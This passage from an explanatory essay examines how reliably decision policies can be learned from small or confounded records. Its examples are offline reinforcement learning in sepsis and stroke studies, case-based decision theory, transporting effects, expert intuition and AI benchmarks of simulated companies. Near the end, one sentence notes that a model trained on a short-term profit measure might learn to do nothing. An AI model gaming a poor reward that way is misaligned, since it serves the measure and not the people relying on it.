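OVISS does not report a prospective test, in which doctors use the policy on new patients, and Murray and colleagues say that most AI tools in critical care also lack one. A trial would need about 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%, by the power formula used earlier. The two groups together would be less than a quarter the size of the OVISS record, and random assignment would remove the confounding. If doctors ignored half of the recommendations that would have changed their treatment, the difference in mortality would probably halve and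 the trial would need about four times as many patients.

### A stroke policy whose advantage disappeared

Rhee tested similar methods on a registry of stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. There were only two decisions, one soon after admission and one at discharge. The six treatment options combined anti-clotting drugs with cholesterol-lowering statins. The outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

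The first reward was mainly the disability score divided by six, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. With this reward, fitted Q-evaluation estimated that a policy from conservative Q-learning scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Even taken at face value, the gain of 0.0101 is small. One level of disability is worth $1/6=0.167$, so the gain is about 0.06 of a level, equivalent to one patient in 16 improving by one level. A trial would need roughly 12,000 patients per group to confirm it.

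Other figures gave reasons for doubt. The effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, even though there were only two decisions. The largest weight was $9.8\times10^{14}$, which means that the model of past practice gave a chance of about one in a quadrillion to treatments that doctors had chosen. In about 450 training runs, the learning programs' own estimates of their policies' value were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Overestimates like these are to be expected when a program uses the same data to choose a policy and to judge it.

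Rhee changed the reward again. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from 743 facts known before treatment, and the new reward counted only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way.

| Reward | Advantage over doctors | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
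| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| As above, prognosis removed from disability only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 | not given |
| As above, prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |

The corrected advantage is small and could easily be zero. A second test used disability after one year for 35,744 of the patients, and the advantage fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

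The third row of the table casts doubt on the method as well as the policy, because correcting only one part of the reward made the learned policy look clearly worse than the doctors. The size of the estimate thus depends more on how Rhee defined the reward than on any plausible benefit from treatment. The p-values are also probably too small, because they come from 15 test runs that reuse the same patients.

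### How severity affected the estimate

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. The disability score reflects both how ill patients were on arrival and how well the treatment worked. Because doctors also treat sicker patients differently, severity can distort the comparison, as it did for the banks.

For example, suppose that half of stroke patients are mild cases and half are severe, and that 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones recover whichever drug they get. Doctors give drug A to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, and drug B to everyone else. Then 72% of patients on A recover, compared with 48% on B and 60% overall. A program that ignored severity would estimate that giving everyone A would raise the recovery rate by 12 percentage points.

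If the program used severity correctly, it would find no difference between the drugs. But a neural network has to learn the effect of severity from hundreds of measurements, and may learn it imperfectly. If it removed only half of the error, A would still appear six points better. Subtracting the prognosis from the outcome first avoids this. Mild patients recover 80% of the time and their predicted rate is 80%, so the average difference between outcome and prognosis is zero. The same is true for severe patients. Neither drug then appears better, however badly the network handles severity.

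This explanation is plausible, but Rhee's results don't prove it. For two fixed policies, subtracting the prognosis can't change the true difference between them. The same patients arrive whichever policy the hospital follows, so their average prognosis $\bar f$ is the same and cancels out:

$$\big(V(\pi)-\bar f\big)-\big(V(\mu)-\bar f\big)=V(\pi)-V(\mu).$$

The fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025 must therefore have another cause. The correction may have reduced estimation error, as in the example. But the new reward also appears to have led the program to learn a different policy, since the effective sample size rose to 2.5%. The corrected reward also left out the first version's penalty for death and bonus for near-complete recovery. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to evaluate one fixed policy with and without the prognosis.

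The correction can remove real benefits too. Suppose drug A does add ten points for every patient. The prediction model learns from patients who have already been treated, so its prognosis includes eight of those points for mild patients, 80% of whom received A, and two for severe patients, 20% of whom did. Subtracting the prognosis from each patient's outcome and comparing the averages for the two drugs then gives a benefit of 6.4 points instead of 10. Rhee estimates that the stroke correction removed at most 27% of any true effect, and describes the correction as a stress test, not a measure of how well the treatments work.

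The gain of 0.0101 may result from the estimator using stroke severity badly, even though a sensitivity check gave the gain an E-value of 18.37. An E-value that high would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden factor could explain the result, but it covers only factors missing from the record, and stroke severity was recorded.

The figure of 18.37 also comes from an unusual calculation. Rhee used the advantage divided by its standard error in place of the risk ratio, so the E-value grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the effect stays the same size. The same result has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 test runs count as independent. The more common conversion divides the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome. For a gain of 0.06 levels and a standard deviation of 1.7, this gives an E-value of only about 1.2, which would have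 indicated a fragile result.

Rhee is the only author of this preprint and works for a medical AI company. The study covers a single registry and applied its correction to only one learning method, although an earlier comparison of five types of method on a common reward had found no convincing improvement from any. Two analyses without reinforcement learning give its findings some support. In one, the estimated benefit of statins fell by 75% after the same correction, though it remained statistically significant. The other compared treatments directly and found no significant reduction in further strokes caused by clots. This result matters because the drugs are mainly meant to prevent another stroke, so disability after three months may be a poor measure of their benefit.

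### A checklist for a claimed policy

Rhee proposes six checks for medical studies, but no one has yet validated them on other data. The list below draws on those checks and on the other sepsis studies. The quickest checks come first, because a serious failure early can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Find out which cases the researchers excluded. If they used anything that happened after the first decision, such as survival to the third day, the results may not apply to new cases.

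2. Compare the estimated value of past practice with the average outcome in the record. If the estimator gets this wrong by more than the claimed improvement, ignore the improvement.

3. Ask for the effective sample size as a number of cases. Rhee suggests a minimum of 10% of the record, but the number matters more than the share, since 10% of 30 cases is three.

4. Evaluate some naive policies in the same way, including random choice, a simple rule that experts would respect and an imitation of past practice. The first should not beat the experts, and the last should roughly match them.

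5. Check covariate balance separately at each decision, without capping the weights. Trust the estimate only for as many decisions as the groups stay alike.

6. Keep the policy fixed and change the estimator, then subtract each case's prognosis from the reward. Neither change should make much difference to the estimated advantage. If researchers tried several rewards, they should report all of them.

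7. Name the most important facts missing from the record, and ask people who made the decisions how strongly those facts influenced them. Compare the answer with the strength of confounding that would overturn the result.

8. Compare the claimed gain with evidence from randomised trials of the same or similar actions. A much larger gain needs an explanation.

9. Look for a prospective trial. Until one exists, the policy is a hypothesis about what might work.

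A policy that passes the first eight checks could still be harmful, because a confounder that nobody thought of may remain. Failing one of them shows only that the evidence for the policy is weak, not that the policy is bad.

### What carries over to rarer decisions

The hospital studies suggest that a large record and quick outcomes are not enough to test a learned policy reliably. The stroke registry had about 1,500 times as many cases as the ministry, but contained the equivalent of only 94 patients treated according to the learned policy. A ministry that buys a policy from a consultant should expect the same difficulties and will have fewer ways to detect them.

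Some of the checks hardly work with only 30 banks. Two groups of 15 can easily differ by 30 percentage points on a common trait by chance, so a balance check would reveal only gross errors. The ministry also has too few cases to fit a reliable prognosis model, whereas Rhee had tens of thousands of patients. It can still examine the exclusions, compare the estimated value of past practice with the actual success rate, and calculate the effective sample size. These checks need no additional data, and they would have raised doubts about the steroid and stroke policies.

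The ministry also cannot run a trial. Doctors who doubt the vasopressin policy could, in principle, test it on 3,000 patients within a few years. At the historical rate of banking crises, governments would need about a thousand years to collect as many cases. Hospital researchers can treat a learned policy as a promising idea to test, but a ministry would have to act on it untested.

It may still be possible to learn something from a record of rare decisions, because many of the difficulties in these cases come from trying to learn a complete policy over many steps. In the sepsis data, reducing the options from 25 to five doubled the number of steps over which weighting helped. A ministry would probably also do better to ask a narrower question.

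The stroke result may also be weak evidence about decisions where past practice was poor. More than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, already received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend, so the program had little to improve. If governments have often handled failing banks badly, a better policy could make a much larger difference. Even a small record might be enough to detect that difference if the rescued and abandoned banks were comparable.

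## Applying past cases to a decision without close precedent

Even a policy that passed all of those checks would have been shown to work only on cases like the recorded ones, and the ministry's bank may be different. Suppose its customers can withdraw their money by phone in an afternoon, while most of the 30 recorded banks failed at a time when depositors had to queue. The ministry has to work out how much it can conclude about this bank from the old cases.

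### When a case counts as unique

Suppose the ministry describes each bank by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether its shares trade on a stock exchange. If each fact is true of half of all banks, independently of the others, there are $2^{20}$ possible descriptions. With 1,000 past cases, the expected number that exactly match the ministry's bank is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{2^{20}}\approx0.001.$$

With five facts there would be about 31 matches. Near matches are also scarce. Of the 1,000 cases, only about one would differ from the ministry's bank on three facts or fewer, and about 21 on five or fewer. Many facts are actually correlated, so ordinary banks would have more matches, but an unusual bank might still have none. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* points out that no problem ever repeats exactly if its description includes the decision-maker's identity and the time.

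A long enough description therefore makes every case unique, but most of the differences don't change the action's effect. A decision is unique in a way that matters if every past case differs from it in something that could change that effect. In the earlier severity example, rescue added ten points for severe and mild cases alike, so a ministry with only mild cases on record could have applied that effect to a severe one. But if rescue works only when depositors are slow to leave, a ministry with an online bank would be wrong to rely on past cases where depositors had to queue, even if the other 19 facts match.

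Philosophers call the choice of a comparison group the *reference class problem*. Suppose governments have rescued 12 large banks, eight of them successfully, and five online banks, two of them successfully. One of these banks was both large and online, and its rescue succeeded. A ministry deciding whether to rescue another large online bank could estimate the success rate at 67%, 40% or 100%, depending on which class it uses. If the ministry knows 20 facts about the bank, it has over a million classes to choose from, one for each set of facts it could match on.

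Narrower classes of past cases are more relevant but contain fewer cases. The ministry also can't learn from the record which facts to match on, because detecting interactions between facts takes too many cases, so it has to rely partly on what it knows about how banks fail.

### Weighting cases by their similarity

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose a model of choice that doesn't require a single reference class. The decision-maker remembers past cases, each consisting of a problem $q$, an action $a$ and a result $r$. For a new problem $p$, each action gets the score

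$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)\in M}s(p,q)\,u(r).$$

$M$ is the set of remembered cases, and the sum includes only those in which someone took action $a$. The similarity $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and $u$ is the value of the result, positive if satisfactory and negative if not. A variant, $V(a)$, divides the score by the total similarity of the cases in the sum, which makes it a weighted average of $u$.

Suppose the ministry remembers three rescues with similarities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The first and third succeeded, which counts as +1, and the second failed, which counts as −1. Rescue then scores $0.8-0.5+0.2=0.5$. The ministry also remembers one bank that a government let fail, with a similarity of 0.4 and a good outcome, so letting the bank fail scores 0.4 and the ministry chooses rescue. If the ministry instead uses similarity-weighted averages, rescue scores $0.5/1.5=0.33$ and letting the bank fail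 scores 1, and would do so even if its only case had a similarity of 0.001. Gilboa and Schmeidler regard the average as less convincing when all the remembered cases are remote, and treat the sum as their main formula.

The sum has a different drawback. It favors actions that were taken often. In one of their examples, an action that paid 1 on each of ten occasions beats an action that paid 4 on each of two, by 10 to 8. But if the decision-maker measures payoffs from an *aspiration level* of 2, below which any payoff is unsatisfactory, the scores become −10 and +4, and the second action wins. An action that nobody has tried scores zero, so a ministry that is dissatisfied with everything in its memory will choose something new, whereas a pessimistic learner would stay with an action that has been tried.

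The similarity judgements can also decide the result, so people who agree about how past cases turned out can still reach opposite conclusions. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss President Clinton's decision about whether to send troops to Bosnia. Supporters of intervention cited the Gulf War, which they saw as a success, and opponents cited Vietnam. Suppose, for illustration, that both sides valued the Gulf War at +8 and Vietnam at −10. With similarities to Bosnia of 0.4 for the Gulf War and 0.6 for Vietnam, sending troops scores −2.8. With the similarities swapped, it scores +0.8.

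Gilboa and Schmeidler offer case-based decision theory as a complement to expected utility theory, for decisions where nobody can easily list what might happen. The theory treats similarity as subjective and infers it from a person's choices, so it can't be used to settle a disagreement about which past cases are similar. It also doesn't correct for confounding.

Analysts can sometimes learn the similarity weights from data. Parikh, Lanners and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes*, did this with 995 critically ill patients with seizures or related brain activity. They used part of the data to find which features best predicted the outcome, then gave those features the most weight when matching patients in the rest. They also fitted a simple model of how each patient responded to the drugs, which condensed long series of measurements into a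 few numbers, such as a drug's half-life. For each patient, they combined the treatments given to similar patients into the treatment with the best predicted outcome.

Their results favour lower doses for mild, brief seizures and aggressive treatment for severe ones, and they offer these findings as hypotheses for further research. The method assumes that doctors' choices depended on recorded features and were already close to the best treatment. Another weakness for a ministry is that the features that best predict an outcome may not be those that change an action's effect, so the method might match banks closely on severity and give little weight to online deposits.

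Relying on a few close cases also makes rare disasters easy to miss. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* describes an experiment in which people choose repeatedly and one option occasionally produces a large loss. Just after such a loss, someone who consults only the most similar past trials may have fewer than five of them, compared with about 44 at other times. That person is then likely to give the rare loss too little weight. Five close cases without a disaster are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level, by the formula behind the rule of three.

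### Balancing close cases against the whole record

*Partial pooling* is a statistical method for deciding how much weight a few close cases deserve. Suppose that across all kinds of bank, rescue succeeds 60% of the time, and that the success rates of different kinds vary around this figure with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 10 points. A single yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 50 points. If the ministry has $n$ cases of the same kind as its own bank, their average should get a weight of

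$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n},$$

and the overall figure should get the rest. With five close cases, the weight is $100/(100+500)=1/6$. If four of the five succeeded, the best estimate is

$$\tfrac16\times80\%+\tfrac56\times60\%\approx63\%.$$

| Close cases | Weight on them | Estimate if 80% of them succeeded | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 10 points |
| 5 | 1/6 | 63% | 9 points |
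| 25 | 1/2 | 70% | 7 points |
| 100 | 4/5 | 76% | 4 points |

Five close cases therefore reduce the uncertainty very little. Unlike the similarity-weighted average, the estimate moves gradually toward the overall figure as the number of close cases falls. A ministry with no close cases would still have an estimate of 60%, with a 95% range of roughly 40% to 80% for its kind of bank.

The estimate depends heavily on $\tau$. If the success rates of different kinds of bank varied by 30 points instead of 10, the five close cases would get a weight of 64% and the estimate would be 73%. The ministry's own record is too small to measure $\tau$. With six kinds of bank and five cases of each, the estimate of $\tau^2$ would have a standard error of about 380, while the true value in the first example is 100. The ministry would have to take $\tau$ from experience with other kinds of policy, or report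 how the estimate changes over a plausible range of $\tau$.

Partial pooling also assumes that the new bank's type is like a random draw from the same population as the other types. If the ministry has a specific reason to expect online banks to do worse, the overall average is the wrong starting point.

### Stating which causes carry over

A causal model can make use of a known difference. Suppose that rescue adds 15 points to the success rate of banks with branch depositors and takes away 10 from that of online banks. In the record, 80% of banks have branch depositors, so the average effect is $0.8\times15-0.2\times10=+10$ points. In a country where 70% of failing banks are online, the average effect would be

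$$\sum_z \tau(z)\,P^*(z)=0.3\times15-0.7\times10=-2.5\text{ points}.$$

Here $\tau(z)$ is the effect of rescue on banks of type $z$, and $P^*(z)$ is the share of that type in the new country. Researchers call this calculation *transporting* an effect. It is valid only if each type of bank would respond to rescue in the new country as banks of that type did in the recorded cases.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, use a *selection diagram* to state such assumptions. The analyst draws the causes at work and attaches a marker $C$ to every variable whose mechanism may differ between the old setting and the new one. A set of facts $Z$ is enough to transport the effect of an action $A$ on an outcome $Y$ if

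$$C\perp Y\mid Z$$

in the diagram after the analyst removes all arrows into $A$. In other words, once somebody has set the action from outside and the analyst knows $Z$, it makes no further difference to the outcome which setting the case came from. A marker on the share of online deposits is harmless, because the analyst can adjust for it as above. But a marker on the outcome itself blocks transport, for instance if investors now react differently to a guarantee.

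Leaving out a marker means assuming that the mechanism is the same in both settings. The old outcomes can't confirm this assumption, so the ministry needs other grounds for it. A randomised trial would have the same problem because its results also come from one setting. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* makes this point about management research, where researchers often neglect how far trial findings depend on context.

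Liao and colleagues (October 2026) combine several incomplete data sets. For example, one country's records might include a usable instrument and another's might include two proxies for bank quality. If the causal diagram permits, the method identifies the outcomes in the new setting from the combined data, then chooses a policy pessimistically to allow for sampling error. They prove that, in the simplest case, the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of cases. All the data sets have to fit the same causal diagram, which would be hard to meet for bank failures in different decades.

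In another paper from October 2026, *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues trained a neural network called PICLE-PFN on simulated worlds, aiming to teach it general causal patterns before it is given a new data set. Each world has its own causal rules, past practice and candidate policy. A program generates histories under the past practice, then simulates what the candidate policy would have produced instead. The network learns to predict the candidate policy's results from those histories. Given a new data set and the decisions a policy would have made in it, the network estimates that policy's results without further training.

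The method had the lowest error in six of seven tests, by up to 12.2%, and ran at least 100 times faster than a comparably accurate method. But the tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data, and the method assumes overlap and no hidden confounding. It works somewhat like partial pooling, but uses artificial worlds instead of the general record. With only 30 banks, the accuracy of its answer would depend mostly on whether those worlds resemble banking, and the ministry would have no good way to check that.

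### Right on average and wrong for this bank

Suppose one of these methods gives the ministry a correct average effect of +10 points for banks like its own. Individual banks still differ in ways that nobody recorded. If the true effect varies among them with a standard deviation of 20 points and follows a normal distribution, the share of banks for which rescue does harm is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0-10}{20}\right)=\Phi(-0.5)\approx31\%,$$

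where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 5 points the share would be 2%, and with 40 points it would be 40%. More cases would make the average more precise without reducing this share.

The ministry can't tell from one outcome whether this bank was among the 31%, because it never sees how the same bank would have done under the other choice. For the same reason, it can't measure the standard deviation of 20 directly.

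As with the earlier emergency audit, the ministry can estimate the value of reducing this uncertainty. Rescuing only the banks that would benefit would raise the average gain from 10 points to about 14, and knowing a trait that explained half of the variance would achieve about two points of that four-point increase. Learning something decisive about this bank before acting may therefore be worth more than collecting further cases.

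### Changes that make old cases misleading

In the online bank example, the ministry already knows about the difference. A policy can also create differences itself. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people anticipate what the government will do and change their behaviour. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

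Suppose that three banks a year fail in a group of countries, and that half of the failures lead to a wider crisis if governments do nothing, which makes 1.5 crises a year. A rescue reduces the risk of a crisis to 40%, and the record shows this correctly. But if governments promise to rescue every bank, bankers take more risks and four banks a year fail, which leads to $4\times0.4=1.6$ crises a year. The policy increases the number of crises even though it lowers the risk from each failure. Policy value as defined at the start can't capture this because it averages over a fixed population of cases, and the policy adds cases to that population.

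To predict the extra failures, the ministry needs a model of what bankers want and what limits them, or evidence from countries that made such a promise. A single unannounced rescue causes less trouble because it can't affect risks bankers took before they knew about it, though it will still affect what they expect next time.

New technology may change only part of a case. Suppose that in the old record, emergency loans stopped 80% of bank runs, and 75% of the banks whose runs stopped avoided a wider crisis. If a crisis always followed when a run continued, the loans succeeded $0.8\times0.75=60\%$ of the time. Now suppose that loans stopped only two of five recent online runs. If we take that 40% at face value, the estimated success rate falls to $0.4\times0.75=30\%$. This estimate reuses the 75% from the old cases, which assumes that banks recover after an online run as they did after runs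 in which depositors queued at branches. Five runs are too few to estimate the 40% reliably, but splitting the problem lets the ministry see that it most needs better evidence on how often loans stop online runs.

For an action that no government has tried, the record has no outcomes. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) extend their theory so that the results of similar actions also count. For instance, a two-day freeze on online withdrawals resembles past bank holidays, when governments closed all the branches. Estimating the freeze's effects from those holidays requires guessing whether it would alarm customers of other banks more or less than the closed branches did.

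### When experience makes people skilled

Ministers and chief executives often make decisions without close precedent, usually by drawing on experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that such judgement deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. They agreed on this even though Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails and Klein had long studied experts who used it well.

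Chess meets both conditions. Masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. Fire commanders are closer to the ministry's situation, since no two fires are identical and there is no time to compare options. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders with over a decade of experience usually thought of a single plausible action, imagined how it would play out, and changed it if they saw a problem. Nurses in one intensive-care unit could spot dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests detected them, using some signs that the medical literature had not yet described. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

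Experience does not always produce skill. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every study, although they used less information. As a young army psychologist, Daniel Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, and he remained sure even after results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. He called this confidence the *illusion of validity*.

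A finance minister may see only one large bank fail in a whole career and will often have left office before the five years are up, so he or she lacks the opportunity to learn even if bank failures are fairly predictable. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Klein, Klein says that major business decisions have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuition, as long as they then test it deliberately. Kahneman is more doubtful about intuition when a problem is unique or nearly so. He adds that experts are skilled in some areas and not in others, and don't know exactly where their skill ends.

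This suggests looking at the parts of a bank rescue separately. An official who has valued hundreds of loan portfolios and learned how each turned out may be a good judge of the bank's losses. But the same official's confidence that a guarantee will prevent a crisis could be an illusion of validity.

Expert judgement is flawed partly because it is inconsistent, and the ministry can reduce that inconsistency without data on outcomes. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The ministry could likewise ask its officials to judge 100 invented banks and fit a formula to their judgements. The formula would apply their reasoning more consistently than they do, but it would keep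 any mistake they all made.

### Learning from one case

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, studied how organisations draw lessons from rare events. They warn that the methods they observed may not produce valid knowledge, better performance or even agreement about what happened.

A single case can still be strong evidence about a policy's immediate effects. Suppose bank customers withdraw 2 billion an hour until the government announces a guarantee at noon, and withdrawals have almost stopped by one o'clock. The guarantee very probably stopped the run, because few other causes could have acted so quickly. The same case is only weak evidence about whether the guarantee prevented a crisis over the next five years, because many other things happened in that time. A detailed history of a single rescue is therefore most useful for checking individual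 steps in a causal model.

Near misses provide additional cases, since more banks come close to failing than fail. But a near miss can support opposite lessons. If supervisors noticed a problem a day before it would have made the bank fail, the ministry could conclude that supervision works or that the bank was lucky. The outcome is the same either way, so to tell which is right, the ministry would have to find out how the supervisors noticed the problem.

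### Does human success show that it can be done?

People sometimes argue that it must be possible to learn a good policy from very little, because good leaders succeed in situations without precedent even though they have no more past outcomes to learn from than a computer would.

One reply is that nobody has established that the leaders are skilled. Kahneman and Klein note that studies of expertise seldom have an objective measure like a chess rating, and usually rely on colleagues' judgement. A run of successes may also be luck. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 executives are skilled and make the right strategic choice 90% of the time, while the rest are right half the time. After five decisions, about six of the skilled executives and 31 of the others will have a perfect record, so an executive with a perfect record has only a 16% chance of being skilled. Kahneman thinks that companies tend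 to promote lucky risk-takers, who then take their record as proof of good instincts.

The leaders may still be skilled, since this reply shows only that their records are too short to prove it. The reply is also weaker against the fire commanders and the nurses, whose skill researchers have examined more closely. But the commanders had learned from many fires rather than a few outcomes, and the same physics applied to each new one.

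People use a great deal of earlier knowledge even when they learn from a single example. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* discusses a puzzle in which a person works out a rule for changing a word after seeing it applied once. The person can do this partly because they already know concepts such as "uppercase" and "reverse", so they only need the example to choose among rules they could already have described.

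A minister who handles an unprecedented bank failure well has probably drawn on knowledge of accounting, law, politics and how frightened people behave. Human success is therefore reasonable evidence that general knowledge can help with a new case, and a language model might acquire some of that knowledge from text. But because the people who succeeded knew much more than the outcomes of earlier rescues, their success is weak evidence that anyone could learn the right policy from 30 such outcomes alone.

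## Training AI systems on simulations and forecasts instead

A language model trained on many texts about banking still has no practice at rescuing banks, and the ministry's 30 cases can't provide it. Developers could try to provide practice on other tasks, by having the model run simulated companies or crises as often as the computing budget allows, or by training it to forecast real events that resolve within weeks. The ministry would then be relying on *transfer*, meaning that skill learned on one kind of task carries over to another.

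### Whether an AI chief executive needs years of feedback

People who write about AI disagree about how far transfer can go, and one of their examples is an AI chief executive. Pessimists argue that training one by reinforcement learning would require either many histories of companies that rose or fell over years, or a simulator of a company's staff, customers and rivals, along with events in the wider world. Neither seems practical. Even a complete record of one founder's emails and decisions would contain only a few clear rewards, such as a funding round or a jump in sales, and would leave out most of the founder's thinking.

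Optimists expect general skill to be enough. A model that has learned to analyse accounts, negotiate and correct its own plans might run a company well without having trained on one, much as human founders do. Alternatively, chief executives might first use AI advisers, and developers could later train an AI chief executive on the resulting records, although these would be confounded like any others.

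Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the pessimistic idea into numbers in 2020, as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. She proposed that the experience a model needs grows in proportion to its *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. In simplified form,

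$$\text{experience needed}\approx N\times H,$$

where $N$ is the number of pieces of feedback that a model of a given size needs and $H$ is the horizon length. If $N$ were a million, feedback every second would require 12 days of experience, and feedback every five years would require five million years. Running many companies at once would shorten the wait, but the developer would still need a million companies. Cotra treated this as a hypothesis and considered horizons from seconds to years, because she did not know which would apply to the most important tasks.

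Progress since then has been faster than a strict reading of the hypothesis suggests. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length. Developers also trained the later models on far more data, so these results weaken the hypothesis without refuting it.

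METR's results are also weak evidence about bank rescues, because a grader can score its tasks soon after the model finishes. Even a short task can have a long-delayed outcome, since officials may plan a rescue in a weekend and wait five years to learn whether it worked. A model that can do a weekend's work might competently value the bank's loans and draft the guarantee, but still be wrong about whether to rescue the bank.

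### Running a simulated company

Simulated companies are a more direct test, because a model's early decisions affect its later ones. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts 16 language models in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with a million dollars and no customers, and the score is its cash on the last day. Each week the model can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large customers and search a database of 19 tables.

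Customers fall into 26 groups, and each customer has a hidden maximum price and minimum quality, so the model has to infer what customers want from sales, cancellations and complaints. Spending often comes weeks before the revenue it produces, and a rival keeps raising customers' expectations.

| Who ran the company | Cash at the end of the best run, in dollars | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
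| A simple rule | 15.8 million | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.4 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

No other model's best run ended above the starting million, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tried still finished with less than it started with. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even when the goal is near. Another possible reason is that a company with no customers can't earn back its first investments in 50 days.

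Ranking models by their best run favours those with erratic results. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190. If bankruptcy counts as zero, its three runs averaged 3.8 million dollars, and an owner who could use it only once would have faced roughly a two in three chance of losing the company. Qwen 3.7 Max had no bankruptcies in three runs, but by the formula behind the rule of three, that is compatible with a bankruptcy rate of up to 63%. All the runs used the same random seed, so they were repeated attempts at much the same market.

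A simple rule that uses no language model beat every language model tested. It fixes prices and product tiers, concentrates spending on a few groups of customers, and adjusts capacity to recent usage. But Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying many combinations on the simulator and keeping the best, whereas the language models started each run without that practice. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the models have poor judgement, though it is better evidence of how much repeated practice helps, and the ministry has no such practice.

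The scores also vary widely between versions of the benchmark. *AI老板500天模拟经营* (June 2026), from the Chinese financial website 金融界, reported a best run of 47.1 million dollars for Claude Fable 5, nearly four times the later figure, and no bankruptcies in two runs. Scores also depend on the software through which a model acts. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse with their makers' own programming tools than with the plain interface that Chen and colleagues wrote.

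A second startup simulation, *YC-Bench* from the company Collinear AI, gave similar results with older models. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million.

### A strategy exercise on which newer models did worse

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) gave 34 language models an exercise that business schools set their students. The player runs a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and an emerging one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the emerging technology's revenue at the end. The models received no training or examples, and Allen and McDonald hid details that a model might recognise.

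OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored highest. It beat the average of 249 MBA students, as did o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. This supports the optimists, since nobody had trained these models to run a battery company. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which came out later in 2025, scored below that average. Newer models had generally improved at mathematics, science and programming, so if skill at tasks with quick feedback carried over reliably, they should have improved at this exercise too.

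Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a bias towards the established business. The newer models earned high profits over the eight periods but built less revenue from the emerging technology. Whether that is bad strategy depends on the weights in the score. An owner who cared only about profit over those periods might have preferred the newer models. The study predates the models of 2026, so the decline may not have continued.

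The ministry needs to know whether practice in a simulation carries over to reality, but none of these researchers trained a model on the simulated company and then gave it a real one to run. They tested whether skills from other training carry over to the simulation.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* at least uses real customers. AI systems think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. All 15 businesses in the trial lost money. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a page of machine-written summaries, each business started with 1,000 dollars and the trial lasted 77 hours. An OpenAI model's five businesses sold nothing and lost the least, 89 dollars on average. An Anthropic model's five made 11 sales and lost 203 dollars on average. After three days, profit mostly measures how little a business has spent, so it is a poor surrogate for long-term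 success. A model trained on it might learn to do nothing.

### Causes that a simulator leaves out

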